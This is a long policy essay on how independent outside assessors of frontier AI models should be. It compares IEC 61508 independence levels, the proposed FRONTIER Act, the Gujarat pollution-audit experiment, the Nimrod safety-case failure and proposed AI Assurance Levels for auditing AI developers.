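Each year, an auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its own published framework, so this review is close to an audit in the IEC sense. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted material and question staff, though the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

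A strict auditor could still approve a weak framework. If a developer rewrote a threshold shortly before its model reached it, the auditor would check compliance with the new wording. The bill would limit this freedom by having the Department of Commerce's Under Secretary for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks and by requiring developers to publish their reasons for any material change.

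Verification goes further, because the licensed organization must also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, which makes it an assessment in the IEC sense. It covers models a company uses only internally as well as those it releases. But the bill counts risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It sets no numerical limit like one rupture in 400 years, so two competent verifiers could disagree because they value the benefits differently.

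The developer hires the verifier, but can choose only from organizations that the Under Secretary has licensed and found independent of the AI industry. The verifier decides how often to report based on how serious the risks are and how fast they change, but must report at least every six months. Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate a milder version before officials see it.

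After a report, the developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

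The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, but the developer failed to act. However, licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury. This immunity may be needed to persuade anyone to do the job, but it leaves the licensing authority to deal with a verifier that was merely careless.

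A verifier can't block a release. If it finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the verifier's concerns are serious but less urgent, it can only recommend corrections and refer legal violations to the Attorney General. Developers that break the verification rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

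The FRONTIER Act has not become law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support for the bill. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them, which would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, fits the description of the FRONTIER Act. Later that month, Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

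### Independence by company size

Under the FRONTIER Act, the independence of the outside check increases with the size of the company, regardless of its models' capability tier. IEC 61508 bases independence on the integrity level of the safety function or on how many people a failure could hurt, not on the plant's turnover.

Suppose three developers each spend $30 billion over three years and train equally dangerous models. The first earns $8 billion in that time, so it needs a licensed verifier. The second earns $4 billion, so it needs only the compliance audit. The third earns $20 million because it keeps its model for its own research, and it needs neither. The third developer's model could be the most worrying, since few outsiders would have used it.

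The opposite mistake would be to require a licensed verifier for a model far below any developer's dangerous tiers. This could happen to a company with huge revenue from other products if the model used enough computing power and the company spent enough on AI.

There is still a good argument for basing the duty on a developer's size. Revenue and spending appear in a company's accounts, and an official can check them without understanding biology or machine learning. If the duty depended on a tier that the developer had assigned itself, the developer could avoid a verifier by deciding that its test results were inconclusive. A rule based on size applies whatever level the developer has given its own work, as the I3 review in ISO 26262 does.

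A company's size is also a rough guide to how dangerous its models are, because the most capable models have been expensive to train. But size becomes a less reliable guide as training gets cheaper, and the bill lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If a small company could build a dangerous model for $500 million, Congress would have to change the law before that company had to undergo even the yearly audit.

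## What keeps an assessor independent

Most outside assessors of frontier models belong to a separate organization, the highest level of independence on the IEC scale. But the developer may still choose them, pay them and decide what they see, and any of these ties can influence their verdict. An assessor without these ties may still not know enough to reach a verdict.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

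IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying and validating systems, software and hardware, names three kinds of independence. NASA uses the same three for the independent teams that check its software. The current edition of the standard (IEEE, 2025) sets different requirements for different integrity levels, as IEC 61508 does.

Technical independence means that the assessors had no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem, preferably with their own tools. In the vessel project, they would work out from the chemistry how quickly the reaction can burst the vessel, without starting from the designer's figure of twelve seconds.

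Managerial independence means the assessors answer to an organization separate from the one that runs the project. They decide which parts of the system to examine and how and when to examine them, and they can report a problem without the developers' approval.

Financial independence means someone outside the development organization controls the assessors' budget, so the developers can't end an awkward analysis by cutting its funding.

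An assessor can easily have one kind of independence and lack another. An engineer from another plant might have the technical independence to work out the correct figure of six seconds, but lacks managerial independence if the project manager has to approve the report before anyone else reads it. The chemical group's safety division has managerial independence because it has its own director and sets its own schedule. But it lacks technical independence if it checks the valve's closing time by rerunning the designers' program, with the twelve seconds already in it. A consultancy might have its own methods and managers but lack financial independence because it gets half its income from the chemical group.

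A text from the National Academies Press calls independence the "most misunderstood" feature of this kind of checking and describes it as freedom to work without interference or restraint. It also warns that managers facing tight deadlines and budgets can cut back the checks when a large software change requires more of them.

The IEC scale mostly measures managerial independence. An outside firm can count as an independent organization even if the company whose work it assesses pays its fee, and even if it reuses that company's calculations.

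### Access and competence

An independent assessor also needs access to the model and the expertise to evaluate it. A virologist with no ties to a developer can't judge how dangerous a model is if the developer provides only the public version, which refuses to discuss weapons. An accountant with full access could read every test result without knowing which ones mattered.

Brundage and colleagues treat access and expertise as requirements in their own right. They would let auditors interview staff and examine the model's internals, the training process, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions. How much access an auditor needs depends on the audit's scope and how much confidence it is meant to provide. Few organizations know enough about model testing, computer security and corporate governance to use all this material, so Brundage and colleagues suggest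 that auditors subcontract or form consortia.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when an assessor depends on a client comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual environmental audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state pollution regulator.

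The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants could shop around for auditors. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200 at the time, and plants reported paying 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

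Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to this kind of audit. Random selection put 233 of them under the new arrangement and left 240 under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

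- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's fee came from a central pool instead of the plant. It was a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
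- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old arrangement. The auditors at those plants had reported 7% of particulate readings in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' figures were slightly below the limit, which made a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean.

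| | Old arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though some readings still clustered just below the limit. Better auditors don't explain the change, because some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one.

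The plants also became cleaner. A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) An honest report posed the greatest risk to the dirtiest plants because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants.

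The researchers introduced random assignment of auditors, payment from a central pool, a higher fee and back-checks all at once, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. They added an accuracy bonus a year later, but gave it to every auditor in the new arrangement, so the evidence that the bonus itself helped is not experimental. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can still bribe an auditor who has a good flat fee. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win business by being lenient, and back-checks alone are a weak deterrent.

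Duflo and colleagues cite separate evidence about payment from Strobl and Xia, who compared two credit rating agencies. One charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake. This wasn't an experiment, but it fits the Gujarat result.

The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. One important difference is that a college can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the result with the auditor's, but no instrument can measure whether an AI model could replace a world-leading weapons specialist. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on separate ownership, certification and compulsory rotation, because Gujarat's ordinary auditors were subject to all three and still falsely passed 29% of readings.

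### The independent adviser on the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed and reached a hot air duct in the fuselage. The British government appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

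The aircraft's safety case was produced between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. BAE Systems then gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the job. The project team later classed the fire hazard as "tolerable".

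As independent adviser, QinetiQ was supposed to advise the project team and check that BAE Systems had dealt with the risks appropriately and supplied evidence of the measures against them. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the review calls its approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". It sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions at the key meetings. Contrary to the relevant regulations and standards, it then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The review also blames the project team for failing to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the case.

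QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems and would probably have counted as an independent organization under IEC 61508. The summary doesn't mention any attempt by BAE Systems to control QinetiQ's budget or edit its findings. QinetiQ's main failing was that it didn't do the work. BAE Systems hid the number of unresolved hazards, but QinetiQ would probably have noticed them if it had read the reports.

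The review also found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and an assessor should have questioned this. Those years included a history of fuel leaks, and the manufacturer had added to the fire risk with modifications in about 1979 and 1989. IEC 61508 accepts experience with similar designs as a reason for a less independent assessor, but a long record is reassuring only if someone has studied it.

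An adviser like this may be worse than none, because the signature can reassure people who would otherwise have checked for themselves. The project team didn't read the reports carefully either, and the review accuses it of having "outsourced its thinking".

In his December statement *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent airworthiness authority. GovConWire (2010) reported that QinetiQ created the post of group safety director after Sir Robert Nelson reviewed the company's failings.

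### What distance costs

The Nimrod case also supports the opposite worry, that outsiders know too little. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes consultants who wrote military safety cases in back offices and may never have visited the type of equipment they were writing about. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew the case existed.

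He found the same complaint in Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. A senior railway inspector told the inquiry that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". Executives said they had been surprised at how valuable their employees' contributions were. A safety consultant complained to the inquiry that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

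Insiders may also notice problems earlier. In 1998, eight years before the Nimrod crash, a team set up by the RAF's flight safety inspectorate reviewed the Nimrod fleet. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Nimrod Review, quotes the team's warnings about low staffing, declining experience and too few resources for the demands on the aircraft. In the notes of a meeting about the team's report, the warnings were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate and the full airworthiness audits later disappeared. Haddon-Cave considered the warnings very prescient, although the passages he quotes are about people and resources, not the hot duct. At Boeing, an engineer asked about the single sensor behind MCAS almost three years before the first 737 MAX crash.

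These cases are good evidence that insiders know important things early, but weaker evidence that they make better assessors, because in each case the organization didn't act on what its own people had said. The cases also come from inquiries into disasters, which tend to record the warnings that managers ignored rather than those that worked.

Some evidence supports keeping assessors at a distance from the project. NASA says its independent reviewers found problems in major projects such as the Space Shuttle well after those projects had gone into operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on them. It credits the reviewers' new methods, tools and perspectives. This account comes from the reviewers' own programme, so it emphasises the successes.

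Duflo and colleagues cite work by Griffin and Tang on one credit rating agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The agency's internal surveillance team was more accurate than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked inside the agency, so the surveillance team had some distance from the business without giving up an insider's knowledge.

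Haddon-Cave recommends dividing the work between people close to the system and people independent of it. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write safety cases in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, also calls for thorough independence in setting safety policy, regulation, auditing and enforcement. This division is sensible because the people who know the system best can explain it to someone with no stake in whether it is judged safe. That person also needs the skill to challenge the assumptions in a safety case, and Haddon-Cave cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly, who observes that organizations too often lack people who can do this.

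### Conditions for assessing a frontier model

Someone other than the developer should choose the assessor and set the fee, as in Gujarat. For example, developers could pay into a common fund, and a regulator could assign assessors and pay them from it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models like this, and for cooling-off periods when people move between AI companies and auditors. The FRONTIER Act bill would ban fees that depend on the result but would let the developer choose its verifier, so a verifier known for leniency could still attract business. The temptation to be lenient may be greater than in Gujarat, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, while an auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant could look for work at hundreds of others.

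A second team should repeat a random sample of the assessor's work. For example, it could rerun a test of a model's hacking ability and compare the scores. Where the result is a judgement, the team could read the same evidence and write its own verdict before seeing the assessor's. Tying assessors' pay to agreement would be risky in such cases, because they might give the verdict they expected from the other team instead of the one they believed.

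QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod safety case was vague, which is a reason to specify in the contract what the assessor must read, test and decide. The assessor's report should also list the evidence examined. Having to list the reports it had read would have made it harder for QinetiQ to sign off the safety case.

The assessor should also design some of the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not only confirm the ones a company chose. This matters most when a developer argues that a new model is much like the last one. That argument, like the appeal to the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, relies on an earlier result that may itself need checking.

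BAE Systems hid its unresolved hazards, so an assessor needs the raw results and the list of open problems as well as the finished risk report. The assessor should also be able to talk privately with the engineers who train and use the model, who are in a similar position to the crews at the Nimrod's base. After the dismissals at OpenAI, those engineers will want written protection before they speak freely.

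The assessment team needs enough expertise to question the substance of what it assesses. The witness who criticised the railway auditors thought they might have followed paper trails partly because they lacked skill. A team assessing a frontier model could make the same mistake if it understood machine learning but not biology. It might confirm that the developer had run a biological weapons test properly without asking whether the test measured the right thing.

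Finally, the findings have to reach someone able and willing to act on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could cut off their electricity. The RAF's inspectors, by contrast, sent their warning to people who could dismiss it as gossip.

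## Which scale of independence would fit frontier models

A scale of independence needs a range of assessors and a trigger, the fact about a model or its developer that determines how independent the assessor must be. In IEC 61508, the assessors range from an independent person to an independent organization, and the main trigger is the SIL. Both the range and the trigger would need to change to suit frontier models.

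### Choosing the trigger

Basing the assessor's independence on the capability tier would be circular, although the tier looks like the natural trigger because stronger safeguards already depend on it. Such a rule could let a colleague check models in the lowest tier and require an outside organization for the highest. The developer would then have to choose the tier before anyone could appoint the assessor, whose most important job is to find out whether that choice was right. A tier set too low would bring a weaker check, as a SIL set too low does.

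Suppose a developer makes 20 tier decisions in a year, across all its models and risk areas, and 18 of them put a model below a threshold. A tier-based rule would send the outside assessor to check the other two and leave the 18 to colleagues of the people who made them. If the two are wrong, the developer has paid for safeguards it didn't need, but a mistake among the 18 could leave a dangerous model without safeguards.

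The tier is still a sensible trigger for assessing safeguards, once someone independent has confirmed it. A filter that guards a model in the highest tier should have a more independent assessor than one that guards a model in the lowest, for the same reason that a SIL 4 function should have a more independent assessor than a SIL 1 function.

IEC 61508 avoids the circularity with Table 4, which sets how independent the check on the hazard analysis must be according to how many people a failure could hurt. The equivalent measure for a frontier model is how many people could die if the developer's finding is wrong. For a threshold about biological weapons, that number is very large, whatever the model scored. It is just as large for a model years behind the best, since any model would be dangerous if it could help build such a weapon. The rule therefore needs a way to exempt models that nobody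 seriously suspects of having that capability.

A limit on training compute could do that job. Brundage and colleagues point out that such limits are precise and predictable, but early versions counted only pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, has since become relatively more important, and so has the compute a finished model uses to answer. A developer can now make a model much more capable without approaching a limit written for pre-training. A model trained on specialised biological data could also be dangerous while performing poorly on general tests.

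Revenue and spending, the triggers in the FRONTIER Act bill, are easier still to check but tell an official even less about the danger.

Novelty is a stronger candidate for setting the required level of independence, because it reflects how little anyone knows about a system. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best, partly because the newest systems are the least understood. They suggest selecting companies for the most thorough audits now practical if they have recently produced a system within three months of the best. Outsiders can use public benchmarks to check roughly how far a released model is behind the best, but they can't check a developer's claim that its new model is much like its last one.

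A definition that relies on time can also exclude models for reasons unrelated to their safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a model frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If progress stalled, few new models would qualify.

The most useful trigger may be the kind of claim the developer makes. A developer that finds that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it can't rule this out, usually has to add safeguards. A finding that the model is below the threshold removes duties and tends to end the inquiry, because few people keep collecting evidence about a danger their company has dismissed. If that finding is wrong, the first sign might be an attack. A company that wrongly assumes the higher tier bears the burden of the unneeded safeguards itself, so it has every reason to discover the mistake.

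It makes sense to require outside confirmation when a developer concludes that a model is below a dangerous threshold, and to leave it optional when the developer assumes the higher tier. This would reward caution, since a company in a hurry could apply the stronger safeguards and release the model without waiting for confirmation. Someone would still have to assess whether those safeguards work.

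A scale of independence for frontier models would need more than one trigger. A limit on compute, or on how far a model lags behind the best, can screen out models that nobody suspects of being dangerous. For the rest, the worst possible consequence can determine who has to confirm a finding that the model is below a threshold, and novelty can determine how thoroughly they check. Any screen will catch some harmless models, and Brundage and colleagues mention that technically knowledgeable regulators could be allowed to grant quick exemptions.

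### Who would do the assessing

The least disruptive proposal keeps the assessor inside the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team that evaluates the company's risk management and reports directly to the board instead of to senior management. Board members usually work part-time and depend on information from executives. Internal auditors would tell them how far to trust it. The auditors could examine how staff decided which dangerous abilities to test for, sit in on discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations. Whistleblowers could also report concerns to them without disclosing secrets outside the company.

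On the IEC scale, such a team would be at least an independent department, and it could count as an independent organization if its management and resources were fully separate. It would be one or two levels more independent than the colleagues who review Anthropic's draft Risk Reports. But Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and wants outside assurance and eventually regulation as well. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too weak to provide credible assurance on its own. These positions are compatible, because a board may reasonably rely on an audit team it controls even if the public has no particular reason to.

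A company can also bring outsiders into the internal team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) favours an arrangement in which a chief audit executive on the company's staff works with outside specialists, so the most sensitive material can stay with employees. The paper also compares audits of models with audits of the systems and governance around them. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most, delays releases the most and goes out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get past safeguards. Confirming a tier decision mostly requires auditing the model.

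An outside firm could instead check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that might do this. The four largest accounting firms know risk management and compliance work and can handle confidential information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR know AI deeply but have no experience of compliance reviews. A team that combined the two would cover most of the gaps, though if it missed something, each firm could blame the other.

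Homewood and colleagues describe minimalist and comprehensive versions of the review, which differ widely even though a company could truthfully call either one independent. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads documents such as published policies and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place but delays nothing because of the findings. In the comprehensive version, an accounting firm and domain experts interview staff and inspect technical systems every year. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas.

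Even the comprehensive version would not establish whether a tier decision is correct. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. If the framework only requires the company to run a trial and consider the result, a company that did both has complied even if its tier decision is wrong, just as Boeing complied with its certification process.

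Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, would give the most critical auditing to public bodies. They studied nine auditing regimes, nearly all American, in fields such as aviation, medical software and accounting. They scored how critical each field was based on the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information involved. Public bodies did more of the auditing in fields that were more critical and had fewer companies. In aviation, public bodies were heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, they only supervised the private auditors who collected and judged the evidence.

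Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies, or auditors they appoint, should be directly involved in tests for critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance, most security work and standard benchmarks. Direct public involvement fits the hardest tier decisions well, such as those about biological weapons, where a wrong finding could do great harm and the evidence is dangerous to share.

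The study is much better evidence of what governments do than of what works, because Stein and colleagues did not measure whether any of the nine regimes prevented harm, and nine cases can support only a loose correlation. A public assessor's independence also matters only if the assessor does the work itself. Aviation scores near the top for public involvement, yet the FAA delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing.

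### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors for frontier developers and grade the audits by how much confidence each can provide. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels (AALs). An auditor at the lowest level mostly tests one system through the programming interface that customers use. Auditors at higher levels see more of the model's inner workings, examine the whole company and take less on trust.

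| Level | Duration | Access | Assumptions about deception | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | outside tests of several versions; some internal information about the system | company statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | part of the model's inner workings; safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | $1 million or more |
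| AAL-3, high | several years | all models in full; authority to examine any system, process or decision | the company may hide things, but the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | possibly several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident records, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | the company may be trying hard to deceive, with ample resources | possibly several million dollars a year |

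An entirely new method of evasion or an undiscovered weakness in well-studied cryptography could defeat even AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues took the idea of such a high level partly from arms control, and they think verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China might require it.

In January 2026, they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

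An AAL describes how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. Although the label AAL-3 resembles SIL 3 and ASL-3, it does not measure how dangerous a model is or how dependable its safeguards are. An AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

AALs mainly measure the depth of an audit, whereas the IEC scale measures how far the assessor is from the people who did the work. QinetiQ would have rated well for distance when it signed off the Nimrod safety case, but it hadn't read the reports, so its work would not have reached even AAL-1. An engineer from the same department might spend three months going through every log and still count only as an "independent person" on the IEC scale.

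The two measures overlap a little. Brundage and colleagues want stricter rules on independence at higher levels, such as cooling-off periods at AAL-2 and payment from a source other than the developer at AAL-3. But every auditor on their scale comes from outside, so AAL-1 begins around the top of the IEC scale. Adopting only the AALs would leave no rule for when a colleague may do the assessment, while adopting only the IEC table would let an outside organization do a shallow one. A rule for frontier models should state both the assessor's independence and the assurance level, for example that an assessor appointed by a public body must confirm a certain finding at AAL-2.

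The Gujarat results suggest that the rule about payment should apply earlier than AAL-3.

### A model just below a biological threshold

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if people who use it average at least 60 out of 100 on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It runs a trial with 40 people, and they average 57. The standard error is 3 points, which is roughly how much the average would move if the developer repeated the trial with different people. The developer finds that the model is below the threshold and prepares to release it without the stronger safeguards.

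The result is less reassuring than it looks, since a model whose true average was exactly 60 would score 57 or lower in about one trial in six purely because of who took part.

The developer has earned $3 billion over the past three years and spent $12 billion on AI, and it used enough computing power for the FRONTIER Act bill to apply. The table shows who would check its finding under three scales. The first is modeled on the SIL table, the second is modeled on Table 4, and the third follows the bill.

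| Scale | Relevant fact | Who assesses | If the score had been 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier-based | the model is below the threshold | an employee who didn't work on the trial | an outside organization |
| Consequence-based | a wrong finding could lead to very many deaths | an independent organization | no change |
| Size-based | $3 billion in revenue | an auditor hired by the developer, for a yearly compliance check | no change |

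Under the tier-based scale, a difference of four points determines whether an outsider sees the evidence, so the people who graded the plans also chose their own assessor. Even an honest grader who hesitates between two marks on a few borderline plans could easily move the average by a point or two.

The size-based scale requires an outside auditor whatever the score, but the auditor checks the wrong thing, which is whether the company substantially complied with its framework. The company did run the trial and compare the average with 60. If its revenue had been above $5 billion, it would also have needed a licensed verifier, even though the model would have been no more dangerous.

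The consequence-based scale fits frontier models best because it requires an independent organization to examine the finding itself. Still, that organization could be a separately managed division of the same company. For a finding that could affect millions of people who have no connection with the company, the rule should require an assessor that the developer neither owns nor chooses.

The depth of the assessment also matters. Suppose the company ran the trial three times and reported only the lowest average. If the true average is 60, the chance that the reported figure is 57 or lower rises from about 16% with one run to about 40%. An auditor at AAL-1 would run some tests of its own but would largely accept the company's account of the trial. An auditor at AAL-2 would repeat a sample of the company's tests, read internal records and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues expect audits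 at that level to detect this kind of cherry-picking. At AAL-3, auditors would have followed the company's major decisions as it made them.

An employee who works nearby might have heard about the other two trials in conversation, which is a good reason to keep an internal reviewer even when an outsider makes the final decision.

### Too few competent assessors

Requiring outsiders to check every finding of this kind would take many more outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that evaluation groups and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, and METR had between 21 and 50 people.

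A rough calculation suggests how many assessors a strict rule would need. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major model releases at about 110 days. At that pace, six developers would together release about 20 models a year. Stein and colleagues think collecting evidence about a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. If a dozen people spent three months on each model, assessing one threat would take 60 full-time assessors, and assessing four would take 240.

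Stein and colleagues reach a similar figure by a different method. They scaled the staff of American regulators to the size of the AI industry and concluded that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of auditors. Their method is crude, as they acknowledge. It gives 100 to 200 people when modeled on medical device regulation and 1,250 to 2,000 when modeled on nuclear cybersecurity. They also used the industry's 2024 size of $25 billion, so the same method would give higher numbers today.

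These numbers are a problem, but they are not unreasonable for an industry that can spend $12 billion on a single developer's AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers and accrediting auditors in specialities such as biosecurity. Big accounting firms could supply managers and subcontract the technical work. Auditors might also need some legal protection, since a small firm could otherwise refuse to assess the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit that would bankrupt it.

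The more serious danger is demanding too many audits too soon. Auditors who can't keep up may produce quick, poor reports that other people rely on. It would be better to start with the few thresholds where a mistake could kill very many people, and to add others as the number of competent assessors grows. The EU's Code of Practice instead excuses a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. That may be unavoidable for now, but the developer should have to apply the stronger safeguards until it finds one.

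### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to worry that outsiders will leak secrets. If an outsider leaked a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), whoever got them could run the model without its safeguards. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reports on biological tests might help an attacker even if the model itself stayed secure.

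Other industries deal with this by controlling how outsiders see information. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. A developer can have assessors work on monitored computers at its premises, log every file they open, and divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried using secure hardware that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. So far, these trials have involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

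Assessors also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. A developer that learns the questions can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will then mean little. This secrecy is an obstacle to using outside assessors, but it is equally a reason to use them, because a developer's own staff can't easily keep the questions from the developer.

Stein and colleagues treat sensitive information as a reason to use a public body, whose staff can hold security clearances, rather than a reason to avoid outside assessment. This seems right for biological weapons, where governments already hold knowledge that private auditors shouldn't have. It is less convincing for commercial secrets, which a developer might reasonably trust to a private firm more than to a foreign government.

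### Release speed

An AAL-2 audit takes months, and the developer may release another model before the audit is finished. Schuett expects even internal audit to cause delays. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. A developer that delays a release may lose customers to faster competitors.

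Much of the assessment can be done before the model is finished. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing aspects, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger another review, and automated monitoring would cover whatever changes from day to day. Each conclusion would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when one of them changed. IEC 61508 also spreads assessments over the whole project. For the biological trial, an assessor could approve the design, the grading scheme and what a score of 60 would mean before anyone took part. This would shorten the final review and make it hard to run three trials and report only one.

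The developer could also release the model before the assessor has finished, provided it treats the model as dangerous until then. In the example, the model would launch with the stronger safeguards, and the company could remove them once an outsider agreed that the model was below the threshold. Waiting for the assessor would then delay only the removal of safeguards. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. A developer whose safeguards aren't ready would still have to wait, but its mistakes would also do the most damage.

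Some delay would remain for models so capable that no existing safeguards are good enough. Objecting to that delay on competitive grounds amounts to arguing that nobody should check these models because somebody else might not.

### No agreed criteria

An assessor needs criteria to assess against. The engineer who checks the vessel's shutdown function has a target of one failure in 200 demands. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and Schuett found no established methods for internal audits. Homewood and colleagues write that many commitments in the companies' own frameworks are so vague that a wide range of behaviour would satisfy them, so a reviewer may have to report that nobody can tell whether the company complied.

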